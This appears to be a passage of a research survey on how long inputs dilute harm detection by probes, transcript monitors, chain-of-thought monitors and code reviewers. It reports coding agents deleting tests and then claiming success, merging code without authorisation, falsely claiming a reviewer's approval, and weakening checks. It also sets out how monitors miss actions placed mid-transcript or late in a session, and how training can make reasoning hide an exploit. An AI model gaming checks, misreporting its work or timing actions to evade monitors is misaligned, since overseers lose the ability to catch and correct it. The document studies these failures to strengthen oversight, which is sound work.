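Max pooling suits harm that is contained in one place. McKenzie and colleagues instead tried to detect conversations in which a lot is at stake for someone, such as requests for medical advice. Their best probes used mean, softmax or attention pooling, which take every token into account. Probes that took a maximum did worse on most of the datasets, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Kramár and colleagues also found that ordinary attention pooling did about as well as any other rule on 12 public classification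 tasks, where the training and test texts were of the same kind.

Max pooling's advantage over mean pooling can grow as text gets longer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to detect made-up facts in three language models' answers, and compared answers of up to 256 tokens with answers of up to 1,024. Max pooling beat mean pooling throughout. Its lead in AUC grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points on one model and from 2.8 to 4.6 on another. It shrank from 1.3 to 1.0 on the third, but that model's answers only doubled in length, to about 390 tokens, while the other two models' answers became about four times as long.

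A compromise is to average the few highest-scoring passages. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested this on exchanges about dangerous biology and chemistry. It worked better than a sliding-window mean, but performance fell when the researchers raised the number of passages to 16, probably because the average then included passages with little relevance. Averaging also still dilutes the score somewhat if the harm is confined to one short passage.

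Kramár and colleagues also searched for better pooling rules with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at maximum-based pooling on its own. This supports their choice, but some of the prompts used to score the designs were long, so the scoring partly rewarded designs that handled length well. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts.

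That design also records each feature's lowest value and combines it with the highest using learned weights, which can be negative. Added text can therefore lower the probe's score, which can't happen with MultiMax if the text comes after the request. At the stricter threshold, the design missed 30.30% of long attacks, about three times as many as the selected probe.

### Training on long prompts

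Training on long prompts also helps. Kramár and colleagues trained an ordinary attention probe this way, and it missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts. The same type of probe trained on short prompts missed 87.88% and flagged 0.0%. Attention pooling can therefore handle a million tokens if training includes prompts of that length. The 1.34% and 1.17% rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts, so the test sets may have differed slightly, and this probe's small lead over the selected probe may not reflect a real difference.

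Training this probe cost 22 times as much as training one on short prompts. The probe is tiny, but its training data take up a lot of memory. In a model with 4,000 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, a million-token prompt produces 8 gigabytes of activations from a single layer. The activations for a few hundred such prompts take up terabytes, too much for the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers had to build a system that constantly moved data in and out.

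The extra compute may well be justified for a single probe that will check millions of prompts, but it adds up when a developer trains many. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. A search through thousands of designs would multiply the compute again. The rolling-means probe achieved nearly the same overall error, 2.64% against 2.38%, without any long training data.

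### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade combines a monitor that uses little compute with one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade of a probe and a language model. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. The language model classifies the prompts in between.

To find the best thresholds, they first send every prompt to the language model, then hand prompts back to the probe, beginning with the most extreme scores. At each step they take a prompt from either the low end, which the probe accepts, or the high end, which it flags, choosing the end where saving language model calls adds the least error. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

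The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent Flash about 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than either monitor alone. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the ranking is uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier got a similar benefit from a simpler method, which sends the prompts with scores closest to the median to the second monitor and averages the two monitors' scores. Adding a language model improved the results even when it was less accurate than the probe, so the two kinds of monitor probably make different mistakes.

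A cascade can only help with dilution if the probe scores the diluted attack high enough to pass it to the language model. With the linear mean probe, most long attacks would probably score as low as harmless prompts and never reach the language model. The language model must also be able to detect attacks in long prompts. Flash Lite would be a poor choice, since it misses more than half of long attacks even when it is given all of them.

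Long prompts also make the second stage expensive. The model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists a price of $1.50 per million input tokens, so checking one near-maximal prompt with that model would cost about $1.50. Under a maximum rule, long prompts are more likely to be sent to the second stage because they are more likely to contain a borderline passage. The 8% of prompts that a cascade sends on could therefore contain much more than 8% of the text.

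The same model card shows that long inputs were still difficult for Google's models in July 2026. On a test of finding the right item among eight similar ones, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 91.8% at up to 128,000 tokens and 54.0% at a million, where its predecessor had scored 26.6%. Spotting a cyberattack request among code is evidently easier, since the older Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about 94% of such requests.

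### Reworded requests and later deployments

The selected probe missed 42.46% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. An automated rater checked that Gemini's answers to the rewritten requests were still harmful. The rewriting disguised the harmful content rather than diluting it, since these prompts were short. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%. The selected probe also missed 26.25% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation. The attention probe trained on long prompts still missed 35.50% of the rewritten requests and 29.34% of the gradual attacks.

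Better activations may help more here than better pooling. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added a short suffix to each input before the probe read the activations, and tested the probes on types of data they hadn't seen in training. AUC rose for every pooling rule, by an average of 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points for MultiMax and 0.6 to 2.1 for mean pooling, depending on the language model. The wording hardly mattered, and a suffix that didn't mention harmful intent worked about as well as one that did.

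Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses against cyber misuse in Gemini products. Google's safety documents give little information about how well these probes work. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes filters on user queries and other inputs, and states that the model's cyber abilities had reached an early warning level. The model card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which accepts up to a million tokens, reports stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Neither document mentions probes or gives a detection rate for long prompts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section on safeguards that operate while the model is in use.

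## Language models reading long coding-agent transcripts

A monitor that reads a coding agent's transcript has to find a harmful command among hundreds of ordinary ones, and often work out whether the user wanted that command. Martin and Roger tested how well leading language models do this in *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026). They point out that real transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for agent monitors rarely included transcripts of more than 100,000. A developer who picks a monitor by its benchmark score may therefore learn little about how well it will work on real transcripts.

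A Hacker News user coined the term "context rot" in June 2025, in a complaint about chatbots and coding assistants that Willison (2025) reposted. The user had noticed that a model's output gets worse as a conversation fills up with distractions and dead ends, with Gemini 2.5 from around 100,000 tokens, and worked around this by regularly writing a summary and starting afresh from it. A month later, Chroma used the term as the title of its report on long inputs. People may notice when a chatbot gives them a bad answer, but a monitor that overlooks a harmful action reports a clean transcript, so the error stays hidden unless someone checks again.

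### Misbehaviour in real sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), of the research organisation Transluce, had a language model judge about 8,600 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. The judge looked for two behaviours, which are examples of what such monitors need to find. One was overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and the other was monitor evasion, where the agent weakens checks on its work without the user's permission.

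The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. The rates in Transluce's own sessions were 0.0% and 0.1%. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the tests.

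A reader can easily miss the deletion in that last case because it is one edit among many and deleting a test is often legitimate. The deletion is a problem only in light of the user's request and the agent's later report, which may be far from the edit in the transcript.

Context rot could also distort the rates. Zhang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on a small set of transcripts, but their checks concentrated on false positives. A second model argued against each severe verdict, and the researchers reviewed disagreements by hand. Checking flagged sessions can't reveal the cases that the judge missed. If the judge caught only half of the severe monitor evasion, the true rate in the public sessions would be 3.8%.

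### An obvious action and a subtle one

Martin and Roger used transcripts in which they knew where the harm was. For the first test, they took a real, harmless session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a malicious action to one of the agent's commands. The action either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran an outside script. It was unrelated to the user's task, so a monitor shown only that command had a good chance of recognising the problem.

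The second test used a subtler case from MonitorBench, a benchmark of agent transcripts, in which the agent maliciously disables a firewall. Administrators sometimes have good reasons to turn off a firewall, so the monitor has to judge whether the agent had a good reason. Martin and Roger left the harmful session unchanged and added harmless Claude Code sessions either before it or both before and after it.

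Both tests measure dilution, but joining sessions is a little artificial. In a real session of 800,000 tokens, the earlier work concerns the same project and may explain or excuse a later command. Unrelated sessions don't provide that context, so joined transcripts could be easier to judge than real ones. But a monitor that reads several projects in a row has to track which instructions apply to which commands.

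The monitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the strongest models of early 2026. Each received the whole transcript and a list of harmful behaviours, such as sabotage, deception and weakening security, and had to begin its reply with a verdict of true or false. The researchers adjusted each model's prompt until the model flagged less than 2% of harmless transcripts.

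They modelled the prompt on one that Anthropic uses to check transcripts automatically after the fact. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of misalignment risk. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they did not test its monitoring themselves.

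### How much the monitors missed

With 800,000 harmless tokens in front of the firewall session, the three models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcript. These ratios can make a small change look large, since a rise from 0.1% to 3% is also 30-fold. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a monitor whose misses rose 30-fold must have caught at least 96.7% of the harmful sessions when it read them alone. That monitor would have looked close to perfect on a benchmark of short transcripts.

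The obvious actions were also much harder to find in long transcripts than in short ones, and none of the three models caught all of them in the long transcripts. Dilution can therefore make a monitor miss even an action it readily recognises in a short transcript.

Detection depended on position in both tests and was worst in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall session and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning (writing out its thoughts before answering) caught 5% of the harmful sessions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also caught fewer than before, but the drop was much smaller.

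Zhang's figures help show what a 5% catch rate would mean. Suppose that 190 of 10,000 sessions contain severe misbehaviour, as in the public dataset, and that a monitor wrongly flags 2% of the others, or 196 sessions. If it catches 95% of the harmful sessions, nearly half of its flags are correct. If it catches 5%, it finds 9 or 10 of the 190, and fewer than one flag in 20 is correct. A team that reviewed those flags would spend nearly all its time on false alarms and might conclude that its agents hardly ever misbehave.

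Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, showed no such loss on cyberattack requests in very long prompts. But Flash only had to look for requests for help with an attack, which are harmful whatever surrounds them. The monitors of coding agents had to check for a list of harms, and the dangerous command looked much like the harmless ones around it. How well a model handles long inputs therefore depends on what it has to find, so a good result on prompts doesn't carry over to transcripts.

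### Why later text hides an earlier action

Martin and Roger found that the models could identify an obvious action if the transcript stopped right after it. The earlier harmless text was still there, so much of the loss must have come from the text that followed.

Language models normally read from left to right, so the later text can't have changed how the model represented the command. The information was probably still in the model's activations at the end of the transcript, but the model didn't use it in its verdict. The attention probe for Gemini failed in a similar way when it pooled scores over a whole prompt.

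Chen and colleagues' tests of guardrails also found harm harder to detect in the middle of a text than at either end. Most actions in a long session fall in the middle, so a monitor that reads only finished transcripts will be weakest where most accidental harm occurs. Martin and Roger also warn that a misaligned agent could improve its chances by waiting until late in a session. If it did, a safety test that ended after an hour of work would be poor evidence of how the agent behaves in the tenth hour.

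### More reasoning

Extended reasoning is the simplest remedy, because the developer only has to change a setting. It lets the model list suspicious commands, compare them with the user's instructions, and return to several parts of the transcript before it decides. Without it, the model had to give its verdict in the first words of its reply.

More reasoning usually raised recall, but GPT-5.4 did no better with a larger reasoning budget when the harmless text came before the firewall session, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget. A developer who raises the limit should therefore check how much the monitor writes. A higher limit may sometimes change nothing because the model stops reasoning once it has concluded that a transcript is harmless.

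Reasoning also didn't fully make up for length. Even when Opus 4.6 reasoned, it missed more harm in the padded transcripts than in the unpadded ones. Reasoning may lead the model to look more closely at passages that seem suspicious, but that helps only if the harmful action is among them.

### Checking during the session

Another remedy is to run the monitor several times while the agent works, each time on the whole session so far. Martin and Roger tried this with a check after every action and with fewer checks, a less expensive option that Anthropic had described in a report on sabotage risk. More frequent checks can help because the monitor sees a harmful action while it is still recent.

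If a monitor rereads a 600,000-token session from the start every 50,000 tokens, each action has at most 50,000 tokens after it when the monitor first reads it. The 12 checks total 3.9 million tokens, 6.5 times as many as a single reading at the end. If the session consists of 1,000 actions of equal length and the monitor checks after each one, it reads about 300 million tokens. At the $1.50 per million tokens that Google charges for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a single reading costs $0.90, the 12 checks about $6 and the 1,000 checks about $450. Storing the model's computations for the part it has already read can lower these costs considerably.

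False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. If each of 12 checks wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sessions, independently of the others, the monitor would flag 22% of them at least once. The real figure should be lower, because each check includes the text already covered by earlier checks and will often give the same result. But the 2% limit applied to single readings, so a developer who adds checks has to measure the false-positive rate again for the whole series.

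Repeated checks during a session remove the text after an action but not the text before it. An action that comes 800,000 tokens into a session still has those 800,000 tokens before it at every check, and that was enough to make all three models miss more of the firewall sessions. Removing the earlier text as well means reading the transcript in pieces, which takes away context the monitor may need. Still, a check during the session may stop the agent before it does more damage, which better detection at the end can't do.

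### Reminders after each tool call

Since the models recognised obvious actions when the transcript stopped right after them, Martin and Roger tried to get a similar effect without cutting the transcript short. After every tool call, they inserted a reminder telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. This takes far less compute than repeated checks. A 30-token reminder after each of 1,000 tool calls lengthens a 600,000-token transcript by only 5%.

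The reminders helped the monitors catch the obvious actions, but didn't help with the firewall sessions that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. This may be because a reminder prompts the model to consider the command it has just read, which is enough to recognize an obvious action. To judge whether the agent should have disabled the firewall, the model also has to recall what the user asked for and what the agent had learned about the system, and that information is still far back in the transcript.

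Reminders may also work because instructions lose their effect over a long text. In Martin and Roger's prompt, the list of harmful behaviours came before the transcript, so hundreds of thousands of tokens could separate it from the verdict. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) offers some evidence from a related task. It gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the small model GPT-5.4-mini, a written procedure for auditing code and checked the results against 24 requirements. The agent passed 8 of 10 runs with a context of about 11,000 characters, but only 3 of 10 in each of two much longer contexts, one of which contained about 299,000 characters of relevant material.

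With only ten runs, luck may explain part of that gap. The agent also had to both review and edit files, and it could fail at either. But the requirements were the same in every run, and 299,000 characters is only about 75,000 tokens, far less than the transcripts in Martin and Roger's tests. If an auditing agent can lose track of its instructions at this shorter length, a monitor may need to see its own instructions more than once.

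Martin and Roger also tried fine-tuning a model as a monitor, with modest results. They expect better training to reduce the problem further.

### False alarms in long transcripts

Martin and Roger kept false alarms below 2% but didn't measure the rate precisely, partly because their monitors answered only true or false. Without the exact rate, we can't tell how much of the loss a different threshold could recover. If the monitor with the 5% detection rate wrongly flagged 2% of equally long harmless transcripts, then on the bell-curve assumption the average scores of harmful and harmless transcripts would be only 0.4 standard deviations apart, and no threshold would separate them well. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the gap would be about 1.4 standard deviations, and lowering the threshold to allow 2% false alarms would raise the detection rate from 5% to about 27%.

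Scores from many long harmless sessions would show which is closer to the truth. These sessions are easy to collect because most real sessions are harmless, but someone has to check that none of those collected contains misbehaviour.

*Paranoid Monitors* found a different failure in a test that used scores. It took sessions from the ShadeArena benchmark in which an agent handles bank transfers and lengthened them with synthetic material. Beyond 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors gave harmless sessions higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones. Lowering the threshold makes little sense in that case, because it would add false alarms at least as fast as it caught harm. The paper proposes that the monitor first keep a neutral record of what happened and only then judge it against the rules.

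Martin and Roger's monitors, by contrast, became less likely to flag harmful sessions as the text grew. The two results are compatible because the tests required different outputs. A yes-or-no question with a limit on false alarms makes a monitor more reluctant to flag a session, whereas a suspicion score can rise as a long session supplies more slightly odd details. In both tests, longer sessions made the monitor's output depend less on whether the session contained harm. *Paranoid Monitors* also found the problem at a length that most developers would consider short, so results at 800,000 tokens don't mean that a monitor is safe on shorter sessions.

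### Differences between models

The missing false-positive rates also make it hard to rank the three models, since one may have caught more harm only because it flagged transcripts more readily. Comparing one model with itself at two lengths is more reliable, since the model and the prompt stay the same. The 2-fold and 30-fold increases come from such comparisons, but they don't show which model is the better monitor, because a model that already misses a lot at the shorter length can't have a 30-fold increase.

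Averages over models can also hide differences between them. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. In one condition, the monitor received a pair of records and a rule for judging them. Average accuracy fell smoothly as the sessions got longer, but only Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B declined, by up to 39 percentage points. The other five models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. A developer would have to test the specific model that will serve as the monitor, on sessions as long as those it will review.

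In one condition of the same experiment, the monitor received only one record, which by design contained no evidence about the right answer. Its accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, the same as guessing. Martin and Roger also ran their monitors on the short versions, so they could rule out missing evidence as the cause of the monitors' losses.

Newer monitors may miss less than the three that Martin and Roger tested, because developers have since released stronger models. Zhang, for example, used Anthropic's Opus 5 as the judge and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check the judge's severe verdicts. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash still had difficulty with a million tokens, and agents' sessions are getting longer.

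Martin and Roger tested only a few kinds of harmful action, each confined to a short stretch of the transcript. They expect harm spread over a whole session to be even harder to detect. Repeated checks and reminders may help less with such harm, because both rely on the monitor recognising a harmful action soon after it happens. Some of the behaviour Zhang found is partly of this kind. To catch an agent that deletes a test and later reports success, a monitor has to connect two passages that look acceptable on their own, however much harmless work separates them.

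## Monitors that read a model's chain of thought

Many models now produce a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that reads this text, sometimes together with the actions, and flags signs of misbehaviour. For example, an agent that deletes a test and later reports success may have written down its reason between the two steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that models often state in their reasoning that they are exploiting a flaw in their training rewards or manipulating data, which a monitor that sees only the actions would have to infer. An OpenAI study from March 2025 found that monitors caught misbehaviour more effectively when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions.

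The reasoning also gives the monitor more text to search, some of it filler. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), people with graduate degrees labeled 1,236 chains of thought section by section. The chains averaged 4,418 tokens, and 27% of the sections were redundant. Human participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described chains of thought as too long, repetitive and poorly structured.

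### Revealing an aim and noticing it

Leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance that a monitor catches a harmful aim through the chain of thought is the chance that the reasoning reveals the aim multiplied by the chance that the monitor notices it once revealed. Longer reasoning gives the model more opportunities to reveal its aim, but it also surrounds each revealing passage with more text.

In a hypothetical example, a model's short reasoning reveals a harmful aim half the time, and the monitor notices 95% of those cases, so it detects 47.5% overall. If longer reasoning reveals the aim 80% of the time but the monitor notices only 80% of those cases, detection rises to 64%. Longer reasoning would make detection worse only if the monitor noticed fewer than about 59% of the revealed aims. Models that reason for longer can therefore be easier to monitor even if dilution is real.

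*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives two reasons why a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can fail: the relevant information is missing, or it is there but the monitor can't understand it. With dilution, a monitor can also fail by overlooking information it could have understood. The reasoning doesn't need to include steps the monitor already knows, however. For example, a model multiplying large numbers can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4.

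### OpenAI's three kinds of test

The most extensive study of how well monitors can use a model's chain of thought is OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), which the company summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. The study used three groups of evaluations, 13 in all, with a total of 24 environments.

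Intervention tests change the model's input, for example by adding a hint about the answer. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change influenced the model's answer. Process tests use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict behaviour that researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

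### How the score works

OpenAI's metric, g-mean², combines recall with the false-positive rate. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give its basic form:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

Suppose a model cheats in 100 sessions and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating sessions and 10 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and random guessing scores at most 0.25 on average.

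In intervention tests, the score uses a recall adjusted for answers the model would have given without the hint. Suppose the model picks answer B in 10% of runs without a hint and in 60% of runs with a hint towards B. The hint then accounts for only 50 of every 60 B answers, and the monitor shouldn't lose points for failing to attribute the other 10 to it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that the score also uses the geometric mean of two specificities, one with the hint and one without. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. With a recall of 0.8 and specificities of 0.90 and 0.95, the score is 0.8 × √(0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.74.

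A monitor with a high score may still be impractical. One that catches 81% of harmful cases with no false alarms scores 0.81, but so does one that catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases. Where harm is rare, the second monitor would overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

Chance can also distort the score. OpenAI ran each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If an intervention has no effect, the difference between the two sets of runs is still positive about half the time, and the monitor then appears to miss an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. In a test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, too few problems showed a real effect from about step 600 of training for the score to be reliable. The fall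 in monitorability that had appeared late in training is therefore unreliable too.

### When models reason for longer

OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that read only actions and final answers. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, but monitoring worked very poorly on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

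Model size also affected monitorability. OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned more could roughly match a larger one that reasoned less, and was easier to monitor. This may be because a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more without writing it down. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the smaller model a "monitorability tax". But it trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend, so the size of this tax is uncertain.

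Larger monitors also generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned more. Extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers.

OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitorability improved when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question, and improved further when OpenAI asked repeatedly. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply. Follow-up questions lengthen the text, but they raise the share of relevant material because the added reasoning is about the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

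Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern with eight methods that shorten or extend the reasoning of the small model Qwen3-4B. They put misleading cues into the prompts and measured how often the model mentioned the cues. It tended to mention them more often under methods that produced longer output, with a correlation of 0.63. With only eight methods, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

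Fewer cases escaped the monitor when output was longer, but the monitor didn't necessarily get better. Yang and colleagues calculated the escape rate by multiplying the share of cases the monitor didn't flag by the share in which the model followed the cue. Models that reasoned for longer followed the cue less often, which by itself lowers the escape rate. The monitor also flagged a great many cases in which the model hadn't followed the cue.

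### Length and what the reasoning contains

To test whether length itself makes models easier to monitor, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models with three methods that encourage short reasoning. On a test of sycophancy, where a model needs only a sentence to mention that it is taking the user's views into account, no trained model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, although some chains of thought were up to 70% shorter.

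Heavy shortening of the reasoning did more damage on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer. At the shortest setting, the g-mean² of Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The losses tracked how much training had shortened a model's reasoning, rather than its absolute length. One model scored 0.49 although its reasoning was longer than that of another model, which scored 0.83.

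The monitor lost information because the reasoning revealed less. When Qwen3-8B's reasoning was shortest, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds.

Longer reasoning can coincide with lower monitorability. Xiong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using different limits on response length. Average g-mean² fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. They suggest that the higher limits encouraged diffuse or redundant reasoning. This result is compatible with OpenAI's because OpenAI compared levels of reasoning effort when a model was in use, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the limit during training.

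A monitor's success may depend more on what the model needs the reasoning for than on how long the reasoning is. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell that a subtle nudge had changed a model's behaviour. In one setting, the monitor detected 12% of these changes. When the model had to reason through several steps to act on the nudge, detection rose to 51%. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. The extra text gives the monitor little information about how the model reached its answer.

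### Harmless reasoning around a fixed passage

None of these experiments isolates the effect of dilution, because the revealing content changed along with the length. No published experiment from 2026 appears to keep an incriminating passage in a real chain of thought fixed and vary only the amount of harmless reasoning around it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers gave five language models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant. The recommendation was either correct or broke one of the user's requirements, for example by being too expensive, and the models could always see customer reviews that revealed any problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied only the assistant's account of how it had checked its work, from no account to eight steps.

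The models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every length. But when the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, false alarms on correct recommendations rose from 39% without an account to 60% with the longest one. Under the bell-curve assumption, the gap between right and wrong recommendations did not shrink, so the models flagged recommendations more readily but were no worse at telling the two apart. A stricter threshold could have brought false alarms back to 39% while still catching about 99% of the errors. Most of the increase in false alarms came from three open models, while two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus changed much less.

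These results give little evidence of how well monitors find a revealing sentence buried in thousands of tokens of reasoning, because the accounts were short templates and the incriminating evidence was in the reviews, not the accounts. False alarms also stopped rising between the seven-step and eight-step accounts, so the claims of careful checking probably mattered more than the length.

He et al. used real chains of thought, but didn't hold the errors fixed. When asked to find all the errors in a chain, language models did worse on longer chains. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, did about as well on long chains as on short ones. One would expect this if dilution hurts models that judge the whole text at once, but the errors in longer chains may also be harder to recognise.

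The results for guardrails and coding-agent monitors make dilution plausible in chains of thought too, but they don't show how large the effect would be. Most of the texts in those tests were far longer than the chains that He and colleagues collected, which had at most 13,246 tokens. An explicit plan to cheat may also stand out more among calculations than a dangerous command does among other commands. To measure the effect, researchers could take chains in which a monitor already catches the incriminating passage and add harmless reasoning from other runs of the same task.

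### Padding learned in training

A model might also learn to hide its aims behind harmless reasoning if developers rewarded it for reasoning that a monitor doesn't flag. The evidence shows that such rewards can make reasoning misleading, but the known examples involve disguise or omission rather than padding with harmless text.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems, using a grader deliberately designed to accept any negative number as correct. The model also earned a reward for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. It learned to exploit the flaw while writing reasoning that looked genuine. An additional reward for reasoning that was more informative about the final answer reduced this behaviour. The monitor failed because the reasoning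 no longer revealed the exploit, not because of the amount of harmless text around an incriminating passage.

Models' limited control over their reasoning may make deliberate padding harder to learn. OpenAI gives its view of this limit in the title of a post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared how well 12 models followed instructions to change their reasoning, such as adding a marker to every sentence or leaving out a certain word. Models that were better at adding text or changing its style mostly had reasoning that was easier to monitor, but those that were better at leaving things out were sometimes harder to monitor.

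The ability to add text on request is therefore not a warning sign by itself. But adding a marker to each sentence is very different from choosing material that misleads a monitor, and Van Deventer and colleagues doubt that current tests capture the second skill. A model might also learn in training to do something it can't do when prompted.

Developers can reduce the risk by not rewarding models for how their reasoning looks to a monitor. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought. In two of its large training runs, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability, though it warns that much larger runs could differ. Some damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports substantially restoring monitorability in models that had lost it through compression or pressure from a monitor.

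Rewarding short reasoning would discourage padding, but it can also remove sentences that a monitor needs, as happened with the medical questions. Developers could look for padding by tracking whether reasoning gets longer during training without improving the model's performance. Such an increase would only be a reason to investigate, since reasoning models already write a good deal of redundant text even when there is no monitor to mislead.

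## Human code review and the size of a change

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, calls such a proposal a pull request and shows the reviewer the added and deleted lines, file by file. Programmers have a rule of thumb that reviewers stop finding defects reliably once a change exceeds 200 to 400 lines. If that is true, reviewers are more likely to miss a bad line in a large change, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

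### Where the 400-line rule comes from

The rule goes back to a 2006 study at Cisco. Over ten months, 50 developers of Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. They used a review tool from SmartBear, which also analysed the data, published the results and still cites the study to promote the tool. In an article for the trade site CM Crossroads, SmartBear called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, because concentration fades.

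The average review in the study covered 1,280 lines, more than three times that maximum. A few very large changes probably account for much of the excess, and Smart Bear excluded some reviews before its analysis.

Smart Bear measured a review's effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. The blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* quotes the details from the company's book. A defect was any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name could count as much as a security hole. The tool's defect records weren't reliable enough, so the analysts counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61% of the reviews found none. Density was often several times the average in changes of under 200 lines,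 and much lower in larger ones.

### Why falling density doesn't prove that reviewers missed more

Defect density is based on the defects reviewers found, but nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. Large changes may simply have fewer defects per line, for example because they include renamed files or machine-generated code.

A falling curve can also occur when a reviewer finds defects at a constant rate but spends the same time on every change. Suppose she finds 15 defects an hour, the rate Smart Bear told teams to expect, and spends 20 minutes on each change. She then finds five defects each time, regardless of the change's size. The last two columns show her recall under two assumptions about how many defects the changes contain.

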